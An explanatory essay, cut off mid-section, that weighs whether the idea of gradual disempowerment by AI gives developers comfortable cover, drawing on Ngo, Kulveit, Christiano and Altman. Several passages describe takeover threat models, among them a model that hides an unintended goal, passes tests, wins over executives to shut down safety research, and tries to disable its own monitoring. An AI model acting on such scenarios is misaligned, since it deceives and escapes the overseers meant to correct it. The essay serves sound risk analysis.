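# The worry that gradual disempowerment gives AI developers and policymakers comfortable cover

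## The two risks and the charge of comfortable cover

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. AI systems would replace people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, and people would lose their influence over all three. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea and developed the argument for it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The same six researchers presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They offered the hypothesis as an alternative to a scenario that AI safety researchers had long concentrated on, in which AI systems abruptly take power from humans.

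Some people in the same field worry that an AI company or government can appear to take AI risk seriously by agreeing that human influence might erode slowly, without agreeing to stop or limit anything.

Both ideas are threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. People use them to decide what to work on, since each step is a place where someone might intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a simple example of the slow case, in which AI systems acquire general capabilities, they displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy. Disagreements over threat models affect where money and staff go, because someone who expects the trouble to start inside a laboratory will fund different work from someone who expects it to start in the labour market.

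### Takeover risk

Takeover risk is the risk that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, seize power from humans by force, deception or both. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the usual argument. AI systems may come to outperform humans in many domains, outnumber them, and sit inside military and economic systems. Some of these AI systems will act to promote a goal. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so many such systems will try to get more of them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that these goals include respect for human welfare. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is serious enough to examine.

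*Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a thread of short forum posts, lists several routes a takeover might follow, including a bioweapon, an uprising of drones and robots, and a political operation. Here is the political route with a few details added. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) uses a new model to do most of its research. Training has left the model with a goal that nobody chose. The model behaves well in every test because the developer would retrain it if it failed. Once it is working inside the company, it wins over enough executives and officials to block rival models and shut down the safety research that could expose it. By the time anyone objects, no institution can overrule it.

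Two responses follow fairly directly from this story. One is technical alignment, research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. The other is a hard constraint, a rule that stops or limits the training or release of a model when a stated condition is met. A developer can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a law can require it.

### Gradual disempowerment

The slow scenario has no such villain, and its machines do what their buyers want. The October 2026 CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates it with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., which employs people to make hammers, run the factory and keep the books. A competitor buys robots and AI agents that do all of this faster and for less money, and most customers just want the cheapest hammer. The head of Hammer Co. has known the workers' families for years but fires the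 workers because the firm would otherwise go under. Firms in every other trade face the same choice.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern from unemployment to control by asking why large institutions have served people at all. Deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, is part of the reason, but they argue that the larger reason is that institutions have needed human work and cooperation to function. This dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. AI reduces the dependence, which also weakens deliberate action. A strike, for example, has little force when the employer can do without the strikers.

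In the economy, firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their labour. Consumers account for about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, money stops going mainly to workers, and firms stop producing what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human oversight would help much, since firms that insist on it will lose ground to rivals that do not. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement of workers before the machines are ready.

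States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even an autocrat must keep the police and the army willing to obey, and a soldier can refuse an order. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on citizens, and automated forces would replace the soldiers who might refuse. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income rather than on taxing its people. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. The comparison is useful but partial, because oil states depend less on their citizens' taxes but still need human police and soldiers.

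The case of culture is the most speculative. Ideas and ideologies have always needed people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, spread and select cultural material, that limit weakens, and an idea may thrive because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give an example in which, they concede, the harm was minor. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat took on a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and even another company's model would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

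The three systems can keep each other in check, as when a state regulates a market, but their influence on each other can do damage as easily as good. Tobacco companies spent decades turning economic power into influence over policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and the policies they win would make them richer and more influential still. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays every displaced worker an income. The workers then depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes, so it has economic leverage over them. If citizens respond by making the state more democratic, they also make it more exposed to whatever AI has done to public opinion. Meanwhile, a country that holds back from AI for its citizens' sake falls behind countries that do not.

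Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but lose control over decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food in an economy that no longer produces for them. The second could end in extinction. Writing about AI takeover, Bales calls humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation disenfranchisement, and people's loss of the capacity to build a good life incapacitation. In his terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, and treats dependence on AI as insufficient by itself. The process is gradual only by comparison with a sudden takeover. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment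 from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that it might take only a handful of years.

Larsen objects that the concept runs several threat models together. He argues that if every AI system faithfully serves some person, the systems will compete on those people's behalf and hand over whatever surplus they produce. On his account, humanity loses out only if competition consumes the surplus, the AI systems were not serving people after all, or the competition wrecks the planet early on. He doubts that these problems have related solutions. A commenter in the same thread replies that he has overlooked groups and institutions, which are distinct from the people in them, already seek influence, and could use AI to gain power over those people. This explains how faithful AI systems could still leave people powerless, but it does not address Larsen's doubt about solutions.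 That doubt matters here because a person can endorse a loose bundle of dangers without accepting any particular remedy.

### The charge

Critics say that gradual disempowerment is a convenient worry because it lets people be counted as caring about AI risk without giving anything up or accepting a hard constraint. A developer that admits its next model might seize power can expect to be asked why it is training the model, but one that worries aloud about the slow erosion of human influence can join a conversation about jobs, schools and democracy, as one participant among thousands, and go on training. They also say that the idea draws attention and money away from technical alignment. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who, according to the notes to an episode of the podcast Manifold, used to work on OpenAI's Governance team, predicted that people would end up misusing the term as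 cover for safety work that does not try to deal with much more powerful systems.

Whether he is right has no bearing on whether gradual disempowerment will happen. A true idea can serve as cover, probably better than a false one, because nobody can refute it. Other critics dispute the scenario itself. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such scenarios about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a good thing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Whether these criticisms are correct doesn't settle whether people use the idea as cover. Likelihood matters to the charge only because, if gradual disempowerment is the greater danger, shifting effort towards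 it does less harm, or none.

### Four claims and their tests

The charge combines four claims, and evidence for one of them often leaves the others open:

1. Gradual disempowerment is easier to endorse than takeover risk.
2. Endorsing it commits a developer to no hard constraint.
3. It has displaced technical alignment work.
4. People adopt it for these reasons.

If gradual disempowerment is easier to endorse than takeover, that should show in which risks people choose to mention. The claim would be supported by company or government documents that discuss the loss of human influence but avoid or play down takeover, and by surveys in which people accept the slow scenario more readily. Companies that speak openly of takeover and hardly mention gradual disempowerment would count against it. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column from September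 2026, fits the critics' pattern. It calls for scepticism about numerical forecasts of extinction and describes people surrendering their judgement to machines as a more immediate danger. But Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what robots can do, told CBS News that many people talk about rogue AI while the slow scenario has not reached the mainstream. If he is right, gradual disempowerment had not become the standard risk to endorse by late 2026, even if it is easy to endorse.

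A hard constraint needs a condition that triggers it, which is difficult to define for the slow scenario. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview from July 2026, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes thousands or millions of sensible delegations to AI that together leave no human really deciding anything, with perhaps no clear moment of loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the remedy "downstream", in how society absorbs AI and provides for people's needs, which is mostly work for someone other than the developer. The second claim would gain support if developers endorsed concerns about gradual disempowerment without attaching a stopping condition. A company rule or a law that halts a model's release because of its effect on human influence would be strong evidence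 against the claim. Such a rule is at least conceivable, since Boudreaux names measurable quantities, such as how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide, and Kulveit and colleagues propose legal limits on AI autonomy. The Indian Express columnist also wants humans to be able to withdraw a system's access and stop it. If developers that endorse concerns about AI takeover accept no binding limits either, then gradual disempowerment gives developers no extra cover.

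Displacement means that one risk gets attention, money or staff that would otherwise have gone to another. It is hard to show because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. The best evidence would be particular grants or researchers that moved from alignment to gradual disempowerment, or experiments in which hearing about one risk lowers people's concern about the other. A slowdown in alignment funding that began as the new topic grew would be weaker evidence, because funders cut budgets for many reasons. Evidence against displacement would include growth in both fields, a new field too small to have taken much from the old one, or an influx of people who would never have worked on alignment. Such an influx is plausible, since Kulveit and colleagues call for economists, political scientists and sociologists. They also write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers'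 intentions is not sufficient. A funder looking for a reason to cut alignment research could quote that line, but it does not mean that alignment is unnecessary.

Motives are the hardest of the four to establish, because a sincere adopter and a calculating one can publish the same statement. Selective use might distinguish them, as when a developer repeats the diagnosis but leaves out every remedy that would burden it, or starts citing the slow scenario just as a legislature debates binding limits. Internal documents or testimony from former staff would be better evidence. Adopters who also accept takeover risk, or who support restrictions that would hurt their own organisation, would count against the claim about motives. Even if that claim failed, much of the worry could remain, since a developer that sincerely finds only the slow scenario convincing may end up with no more hard constraints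 than a cynical one.

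## The argument that a slow, diffuse risk gives cover, and the replies

Ngo made his prediction in a thread on a forum where AI safety researchers debate. He wrote it after Kulveit put the paper online on 30 January 2025, since one of its authors answers him in the thread, and no later than February 2026, when a copy of the thread was stored. The prediction was therefore between seven and twenty months old in early October 2026.

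Ngo expects the term "gradual disempowerment" to be misused in the same way as the writings of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his view, those writings corrected real mistakes in the field, but they also let people at AI companies call their projects safety work even when the projects did not aim to cope with much more powerful systems. Ngo does not argue that gradual disempowerment is false or unimportant, and he admits that he does not know what to do about the misuse, beyond avoiding the term himself. He groups his own research under headings such as "understanding power" because he thinks that trying to understand something is more productive than building a movement around a class of threat models.

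Later in the thread he says he has in mind people who are uncomfortable with the concept of AI takeover, and that the slow scenario lets them count themselves as part of the AI safety coalition when it suits them. This differs from his opening complaint. A researcher who wants cover for a project has to explain why it reduces the risk, and colleagues can challenge that explanation, whereas an executive or official who only wants to belong to the coalition can do so with a sentence in a speech.

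### How the cover would work

In Ngo's account, the mechanism starts with discomfort at talk of takeover and ends with membership of the coalition, but he leaves out the steps between them. He also never mentions hard constraints. The closest he comes is an aside about a company leader who used a related idea to justify moving fast. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction based on whose system fails, who must act, by when, and whether anyone can check.

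If an AI system seized power, a particular developer would have trained it, and it would be clear whom to blame. In the slow scenario, the failure lies in how firms, governments and media behave, so a developer can discuss it at length without admitting a defect in its products.

A slow risk also shifts responsibility for acting away from developers. A developer that fears takeover can decline on its own to train a model, or hold back its release, but keeping human officials in post, redistributing income and protecting elections are jobs for governments and voters. A developer can also say that pausing over takeover would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, which weakens the contrast. But then it is explaining why it will not do something it could do, whereas in the slow scenario it can say, with some truth, that most of the remedies are outside its control.

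Takeover also comes with a deadline, since the precautions have to be in place before the dangerous model runs. There is no clear deadline when people lose influence over thousands of decisions. The name makes this worse, and one commenter under *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay discussed below, bets that most readers take "gradual" to mean many decades. Rob Miles, according to a participant in Ngo's thread, suggested "inexorable disempowerment" instead. A critic asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge, and a developer that expects them to emerge slowly has an easy reason to agree.

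The last difference is in how easily outsiders can check a developer's conduct. An outside tester can try to find out whether a model deceives its developers, and anyone can see whether the developer released it anyway. The test may be poor, but it concerns one model and one decision. Figures on how often people overrule AI recommendations would show a hospital or a ministry growing dependent, but someone would still have to decide which developer had done wrong and how low the figure must fall to count as wrongdoing.

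### One company, two endorsements

Suppose a developer called Tarn is about to train a model that could do most of Tarn's research, and its chief executive tells a newspaper that such a model might deceive its makers and seize power. The statement doesn't commit Tarn to anything, but the reporter then asks why Tarn is training the model, and the answer goes on the record. If a tester later catches the model trying to switch off its own monitoring, Tarn's staff, its rivals and a parliamentary committee can all quote the chief executive. They can also demand a simple rule, that Tarn will not release a model that tries to disable monitoring in a test run by outsiders. Tarn can reject the rule, but it will have to do so publicly.

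Now suppose the chief executive says instead that people may slowly lose their influence as AI takes over their work. The reporter then asks what society should do. Tarn pays for an economics institute, publishes figures on jobs and calls for a debate about taxing AI profits. All of this may be useful, and the training run starts on schedule and nobody can point to a contradiction. Three years later, wages make up a much smaller share of national income. Critics say Tarn's software helped cause this. Tarn replies that competitors sold the same software, that parliament never passed the tax, and that nobody had named a level at which sales should stop.

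Tarn could have bound itself here too, by refusing to sell systems that decide benefit claims unless a human official has the time to read the file and the power to overrule the system. That rule would cost Tarn money, and outsiders could check whether Tarn followed it. But the slow scenario doesn't imply any particular rule as readily as the takeover scenario implies "do not release", so someone would have to devise one and persuade Tarn that it was the right one.

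Neither belief commits the company to anything, though the missing promise is easier to notice when the worry is takeover. If Tarn's chief executive voices both worries, the second doesn't weaken the first, and the questions about the training run remain. The slow scenario therefore gives a company little cover unless it replaces talk of takeover. Ngo seems to see this, since he says that what matters is how strongly people are motivated to use the idea to displace takeover in the stories they tell themselves.

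### The replies to Ngo

The co-author who answered Ngo agreed that the risk existed but said that it mostly did not match practical experience so far. The co-author considers the idea awkward for anyone who wants to show that routine work inside an AI company is the best thing to do. The co-author does not explain why, but one reason is that making a company's models a little more obedient does nothing about a loss of control that could happen even with perfectly obedient models.

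The co-author also described an odd coalition of people who would rather not think about the idea. Pessimists in the tradition of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect AI to kill everyone soon, say it distracts people from being frightened of that. Optimists about both alignment and the AI companies say it distracts from helping the good company win. Others would prefer a neat technical puzzle that doesn't involve asking who holds power. The optimists matter most here because the idea is supposed to be convenient for them, yet the co-author says they dismiss it. This is the impression of one person with a stake in the idea, who gives no names or numbers.

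The co-author objected that "understanding power" cannot replace "gradual disempowerment", because the first names a field of study and the second names a process. Anyone who gives up the term "gradual disempowerment" must either invent a new one for the same process or stop thinking about it. The co-author and colleagues had also tried not to build a movement. They gathered researchers under the drier label "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", although their own term would have been easier to promote.

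Ngo agreed that avoiding the term altogether was too strong, and now proposed using it only for the specific threat model, never as a label for a group of people. He praised the authors' choice of term and conceded that "understanding power" was far from an adequate replacement. But he still predicted misuse. He wrote that he would not expect to see it yet, because the people then engaged with the idea were mostly sincere, and many already accepted takeover risk. He expected it to come later, from different people.

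Other writing by two of the paper's six authors supports what he says about their sincerity. They are not using gradual disempowerment to avoid dealing with AI takeover. Duvenaud thinks that work on the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its developers, is still under-funded in absolute terms, and he calls gradual disempowerment a much less "shovel-ready" discipline. Another author wrote that a decent part of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking that it makes takeover more likely.

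People who worry about slower risks are not always relaxed about AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks it likely that at least one of several "non-takeover" risks will stay unacceptably high without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. His examples overlap with gradual disempowerment. Concentration of power may follow from the economics of advanced AI and have no good solution, and a defence against machine persuasion may have to wait for progress in philosophy. Another forum commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or of extreme concentration of power, at about 40%, against about 10% for takeover by a scheming AI once developers had taken precautions. The commenter used this estimate to attack developers for pressing ahead on a promise of alignment before anyone had properly assessed the other risks. Both writers see the slow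 dangers as a reason to slow down, because patching one model will not remove them, so these dangers give cover only if readers don't reach the same conclusion.

Ngo would instead prefer a research field built around "empowering humans" that addresses takeover and gradual disempowerment together, much as fully understanding the inside of AI models would help whether AI progress turns out fast or slow. He expects a group that forms around this idea to be more productive and harder to capture. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* develops a related scheme called fractal empowerment, in which a stronger party that wants to help a weaker one should increase the weaker party's power rather than aim directly at its welfare, because welfare can serve as a pretext. An agent can promise to conquer people first and empower them afterwards, and then never empower them. Virtues such as loyalty and integrity matter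 in the scheme because they make it harder for a strong party to divide weaker ones and defeat them separately.

Ngo's alternative, "empowering humans", is somewhat useful as a standard for judging behaviour because it depends on whether people hold more power now. But the label seems at least as easy for companies to adopt as "gradual disempowerment". Any company that sells an AI assistant can claim to empower its users, and Ngo does not explain in the thread what would stop it. He says someone must first develop the concept into a proper research field, and until that happens, "empowering humans" commits a company to even less than gradual disempowerment does.

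Jackson Wagner and another commenter worry instead that campaigners who mostly want to talk about the present-day harms of AI will take over the term. In one version of the argument, the long-term threat is real, but explaining it means talking a good deal about fairly small current harms, so people interested only in those harms can easily take over the issue. At best, they would draw resources away from work on the long-term problem. At worst, one political party would come to favour human disempowerment and another to oppose it, and the opponents would become ineffective because every other cause had attached itself to theirs.

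This would hurt AI safety researchers but give developers little cover. Campaigners against job losses or automated benefit decisions tend to want rules, many of which would apply to AI companies. If the commenters are right, concern about the slow scenario could displace alignment work while leading to more constraints on developers, so evidence of that displacement would not show that developers are getting cover.

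### The opposite charge

In February 2025, within weeks of the paper, Kulveit (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that people were avoiding the slow scenario. Over about eighteen months of conversations, he had noticed that intelligent people who could discuss other existential risks from AI kept turning away from this one, often towards "more 'comfortable', familiar forms of AI risk". Ngo expects people to escape from takeover into gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit saw them moving in the opposite direction.

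Kulveit calls one pattern of reply a shell game because it keeps moving the problem to another system. Someone who hears that automation will weaken people's economic power answers that the state will redistribute income. If they hear that the state will need its citizens less, they point to democratic institutions and culture, and if culture comes into doubt, they return to economics or government. Each reply is sensible by itself, but all three systems weaken together, so shifting the problem puts more strain on the remaining systems. Kulveit found this pattern especially common among specialists in one of the three.

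The other pattern is that researchers flinch from the argument. Some accept that AI could make people less economically relevant, then turn to whether machines will ever outcompete humans at massage. Others treat the argument as a version of an older one, such as Christiano's account of AI systems that seek influence.

Alignment researchers often gave Kulveit another answer, that either aligned AI will solve the problem later or humanity is doomed anyway. He takes this more seriously, but objects that it assumes an AI aligned to you personally. A large company or a government is more likely to build a superhuman system, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what that institution wants and how much it needs people. Solving the technical problem would not settle whose wishes the system serves.

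He also offers an explanation based on incentives. He thinks it is not in a frontier developer's interest for its researchers to engage too deeply with these arguments. The companies grew out of worries about the technical risks of AI and about power, and they planned for a good outcome when influence over the technology seemed enough to achieve one. It is unclear how much leverage they have in the slow scenario. Outside the companies, careers and grants depend on established ways of thinking about AI risk, and he guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

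His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei describes progress in biology in detail, but on the economy he writes that the current set-up will stop making sense and that society will need a broader conversation about how to organise it. Kulveit reads this as forced optimism about where the whole enterprise ends. A supporter of Ngo's charge could use the same passage, since Amodei acknowledges something close to gradual disempowerment and names a conversation as the remedy. Kulveit posted *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* on the forum LessWrong, where one reader doubted that anybody can deliberately steer change on that scale through such conversations. Another thought that the governance and "societal preparedness" teams at AI companies have almost no influence on their employers' decisions.

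Kulveit calls the essay a subjective account that his co-authors do not necessarily share, says he is not accusing individual researchers of bad choices, and ends by admitting that he does not know what is really going on. He regards the risk of a sudden loss of control as real and unacceptably high, and accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if no sudden loss of control comes first.

Readers on LessWrong offered more mundane explanations. One told Kulveit to stop psychoanalysing people who had heard a short summary, thought it wrong and moved on. This reader had stopped after the executive summary, expecting power to be more concentrated and AI progress faster than the scenario supposes. Kulveit answered that he was describing how people engage with the argument, since most people ignore most arguments anyway, and that people outside this community engage with it differently. Another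 reader blamed lack of time, saying that big theories about AI are plentiful and mostly bad, so researchers dismiss them quickly, and that a recommendation from someone prestigious would help the paper more than a 50% improvement in its arguments. Kulveit replied that the introduction takes ten minutes and little effort to read. The reader, who knew the authors and much of the related work, had spent twenty to thirty minutes on the paper and had not found it trivial. A third commenter thought most people consciously prefer threat models that seem more definite and easier to start work on, and asked Kulveit for detailed examples of how a state or a democracy would actually change.

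### Whether anyone can test either charge

Ngo's forecast has no date and no threshold. One official who brings up gradual disempowerment to change the subject from takeover would arguably fulfil it, and no number of sincere adopters could refute it, because he expects the insincere ones to arrive later. Ideas may well spread that way, but it means that the co-author's experience, the only evidence anyone in the thread offered against him, cannot count against his forecast. A testable version would name a group and a year. He might predict, for instance, that by the end of 2027 most executives and officials who cite gradual disempowerment in public will never have acknowledged takeover risk.

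Kulveit was describing past conversations, so his claim needs no deadline. The difficulty is that almost any rejection can be counted as a flinch, whether the listener changes the subject, argues about the economic model or compares the idea with an older one. Some critics do engage with the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises specific objections, which is ordinary disagreement. The shell game is easier to check, because specialists publish. A reader could collect what economists, political scientists and scholars of culture write about AI and see whether each group relies on the others' systems to prevent the harm. To test the claim about incentives, it would be useful to compare company researchers with equally busy people who have no stake in the companies. If both groups drop the argument at the same rate, lack of time is enough to explain it.

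Ngo and Kulveit also both observe that a belief suits someone and then suggest that this is why the person holds it. Neither accuses people of calculated lying. Ngo talks about internal narratives, and Kulveit about how institutions make some things hard to think about, so a sincere denial would not show that either man was wrong. But Ngo expects a researcher at an AI company to find gradual disempowerment attractive because it is milder than takeover, while Kulveit expects such a researcher to find it threatening because it casts doubt on the company's whole plan. If interests alone were enough to explain a belief, a developer's interests would explain its staff's view whether they endorsed the idea or dismissed it.

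Ngo's and Kulveit's charges are compatible if they concern different parts of the same idea. A developer could be happy to discuss jobs, retraining and a future conversation about the economy, while avoiding the claim that people might lose control even when every product works as intended. Ngo would call that cover and Kulveit would call it a flinch. The useful evidence is therefore how much of the argument an endorser accepts. A mention of "gradual disempowerment" in a speech is poor evidence for either charge.

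Evidence about motive is scarce in both discussions. One technical alignment researcher, commenting on Kulveit's essay, admitted to an impulse to dismiss worries of this kind. The researcher had not read the paper, but had met similar arguments a few months earlier, found them important and could not refute them. Dismissing them was tempting because the researcher had many ideas about what to do in technical alignment and none about what to do here. The researcher still thought it right to continue with the alignment work, which was going well, and urged others to consider switching. This is only one person's account, and it supports Kulveit's charge more than Ngo's. The motive was a preference for problems one knows how to work on, and had little to do with protecting an employer. Someone who can see nothing useful to do about takeover might drift towards gradual disempowerment for the same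 reason.

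## Earlier ideas said to have given cover

Ngo expects people to misuse the idea of gradual disempowerment because he thinks people misused some earlier ideas. He points to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, several of Christiano's writings, and a Vox article that retold Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). He also points to an argument by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which Ngo reads as a justification for racing to build advanced AI. An idea gave cover only if somebody used it to avoid a burden or a hard constraint, so a mild tone or a journalist's mistake is not enough evidence.

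### *Concrete Problems* and work that may not scale

Christiano wrote *Concrete Problems* with five colleagues, including Amodei, who was then at Google. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident that machine-learning systems might cause. The robot might knock over a vase because its objective mentions only dirt, or shut off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or bring habits learned on a factory floor into an office, where they are dangerous. It might also fail to learn what to throw away if people can check its choices only occasionally.

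"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately sets superintelligence aside. It argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion speculative. It also argues that case-by-case fixes will not be enough as systems become more autonomous, so its concerns extend to stronger systems.

Ngo complains that such writings gave cover to work that "isn't even trying to be scalable" to much more powerful systems. A method scales in this sense if it still works when the system is far more capable than the people supervising it. Asking people to rate an AI system's answers works as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano has described a case where this stops working, in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either approve the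 design and see what happens, or reject designs they cannot understand, including good ones.

*Concrete Problems* does discuss "scalable oversight", but mainly as a way to save human time. It covers how a robot can learn from rare checks, and assumes that the person checking understands the answer. Someone could therefore work on scalable oversight as the paper defines it and never face the accelerator problem. This is the paper's best support for Ngo's reading. But he doesn't name a project, company or person who relied on the paper, so his account is an insider's impression that may well be accurate but that outsiders can't check.

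The rival reading is that this research produced methods that developers still use. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed that an AI system could learn a task from human judgements. For instance, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from people repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. OpenAI later applied the same approach to language models. In OpenAI's early 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman presents the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as early progress on making models "aligned and steerable".

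That success doesn't settle the matter, because training on human ratings also made the models much better products. A developer would have wanted the method even if nobody had worried about AI risk, and its wide use is little evidence of whether it will work on systems that people can't judge. The two purposes are also hard to separate in Altman's statement, where he calls it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately and says that OpenAI's best safety work has come from its most capable models. A company that believes this can count a lot of ordinary product work as safety. Yet he also wants the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, and measuring that ratio requires telling the two apart.

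Christiano himself took scaling seriously. His proposal, iterated amplification, has people use AI assistance to supervise a slightly stronger system, then use that system to help supervise the next. OpenAI's plan in the same statement similarly has AI help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models. Christiano also warned in 2019 that once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the defences against them must be automated too, and that the automated defences may start seeking influence themselves. Any researchers who used his work to justify methods that were never meant to scale would have had to ignore much of it.

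### Christiano's two scenarios and the Vox article

*What failure looks like* opens by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly defeats humanity. Christiano offers two scenarios he considers more realistic if people fail to solve what he calls intent alignment.

In Part I, the world goes out "with a whimper". Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, so it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to persuade voters than to help them work out what they want. At first people correct the measures when they go wrong. Over time the system becomes too complicated for that, and police forces create a false sense of security while companies manipulate their customers. States that try to slow the process fall behind. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone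 agrees that something has gone wrong.

Christiano's scenario is close to gradual disempowerment, except that his machines pursue a poor substitute for what people want, while the machines Kulveit and colleagues describe may be perfectly obedient.

Part II ends "with a bang". Training rewards any system that performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well until it has enough. Such systems make themselves useful, look harmless, and spread through companies, police forces and armies. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. The systems no longer gain by cooperating, and people cannot recover. Christiano adds a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and the systems ignore it.

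Dylan Matthews's Vox article is titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Matthews writes that the first scenario "envisions human irrelevance" rather than human extinction exactly. In his account of the second, people come to rely on AI systems, the systems fail, and society breaks down, leaving machines that are very good at persuading people. He illustrates influence with the example of a start-up founder, who needs it over investors and engineers.

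The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments under Christiano's essay that its phrasing systematically misled readers into believing that no robot armies seize control, and he used the Vox article as his example. He pointed out that in Part II, AI systems end up controlling or creating the military force and expropriating humanity. He also thought Matthews had mistaken the source of the danger, which has little to do with skill at persuading investors. Systems that tend to grow in power and number outlast those that don't, much as living things do, and this can bring them into armed conflict with people.

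Christiano agreed about the mistake. He counted control of the military as a central example of influence, and thought he should change the word. He also accepted that there had been a miscommunication about how the story ends, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still defended the description of an order that nobody obeys as basically accurate. He added that Part I was also misleading because the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker. He expected a robot takeover to follow it, perhaps about a year later.

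According to Ngo, Christiano and Vox both wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scenarios, so Christiano played down the robot armies, and Vox then misread him in a way that played them down further. Christiano gave different reasons when he answered Shulman. He wanted to describe the last period in which people could still act, since by the time robot armies are killing everyone it is far too late. He also left the armies out because he thought that picturing killer robots makes alignment look easier than it is, as people imagine they only need to stop machines from killing.

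Writers also had an ordinary reason to avoid the Terminator, since the film suggests machines that hate people. Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, wanted to dismiss this "cartoon fear" before discussing the real argument, in which AI systems harm people as a means to some other end. A journalist who corrects the idea that the machines hate people can easily drop the idea that they use military force as well. Christiano was unsure whether Vox had misunderstood Part II and built its story on the misunderstanding, or had chosen the story first and fitted Part II to it.

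The Vox article therefore shows that a single retelling can leave the takeover out of a takeover scenario, but it doesn't show that anyone gained cover. Matthews was still describing a disaster, and neither Ngo nor Shulman mentions a company or an official who used the article to avoid a demand. Many specialists understood the essay well enough. One reviewer on LessWrong recognised Part II as the classic treacherous turn, spread across many systems instead of one, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, called it a good description of what he was trying to prevent. Later posts that link to the essay include *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* and a 2025 list of technical safety research that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to support. In that community, at least, the essay doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from takeover.

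Ngo had criticised the essay long before he used it as a precedent. When he reread it some time after its publication, he found Part II too vague about whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before people could no longer recover, and he became less confident in the scenario. That vagueness is probably a bigger reason the robot armies dropped out of later accounts of the essay than any wish to be reassuring.

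### Altman's case for short timelines

*Planning for AGI and beyond* sets out how OpenAI meant to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It describes four possible futures, in which the time until AGI is short or long and the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful systems is slow or fast. Altman writes that many people at OpenAI think the safest of the four combines "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

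Many people who fear takeover agree that a slow takeoff is safer. Christiano calls a fast one a possible key risk factor, though he also says he is scared even if there are several years. This alone is no reason to hurry. The argument for hurrying depends on Altman's claim, quoted in the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that shorter timelines are more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

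A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If AGI arrives while chips are scarce, its developers must wait for more hardware before they can build something far stronger, which gives society time to adapt. If chips are already plentiful, they could scale it up almost at once. Altman adds that shorter timelines seem "more amenable to coordination", and that a slower takeoff gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

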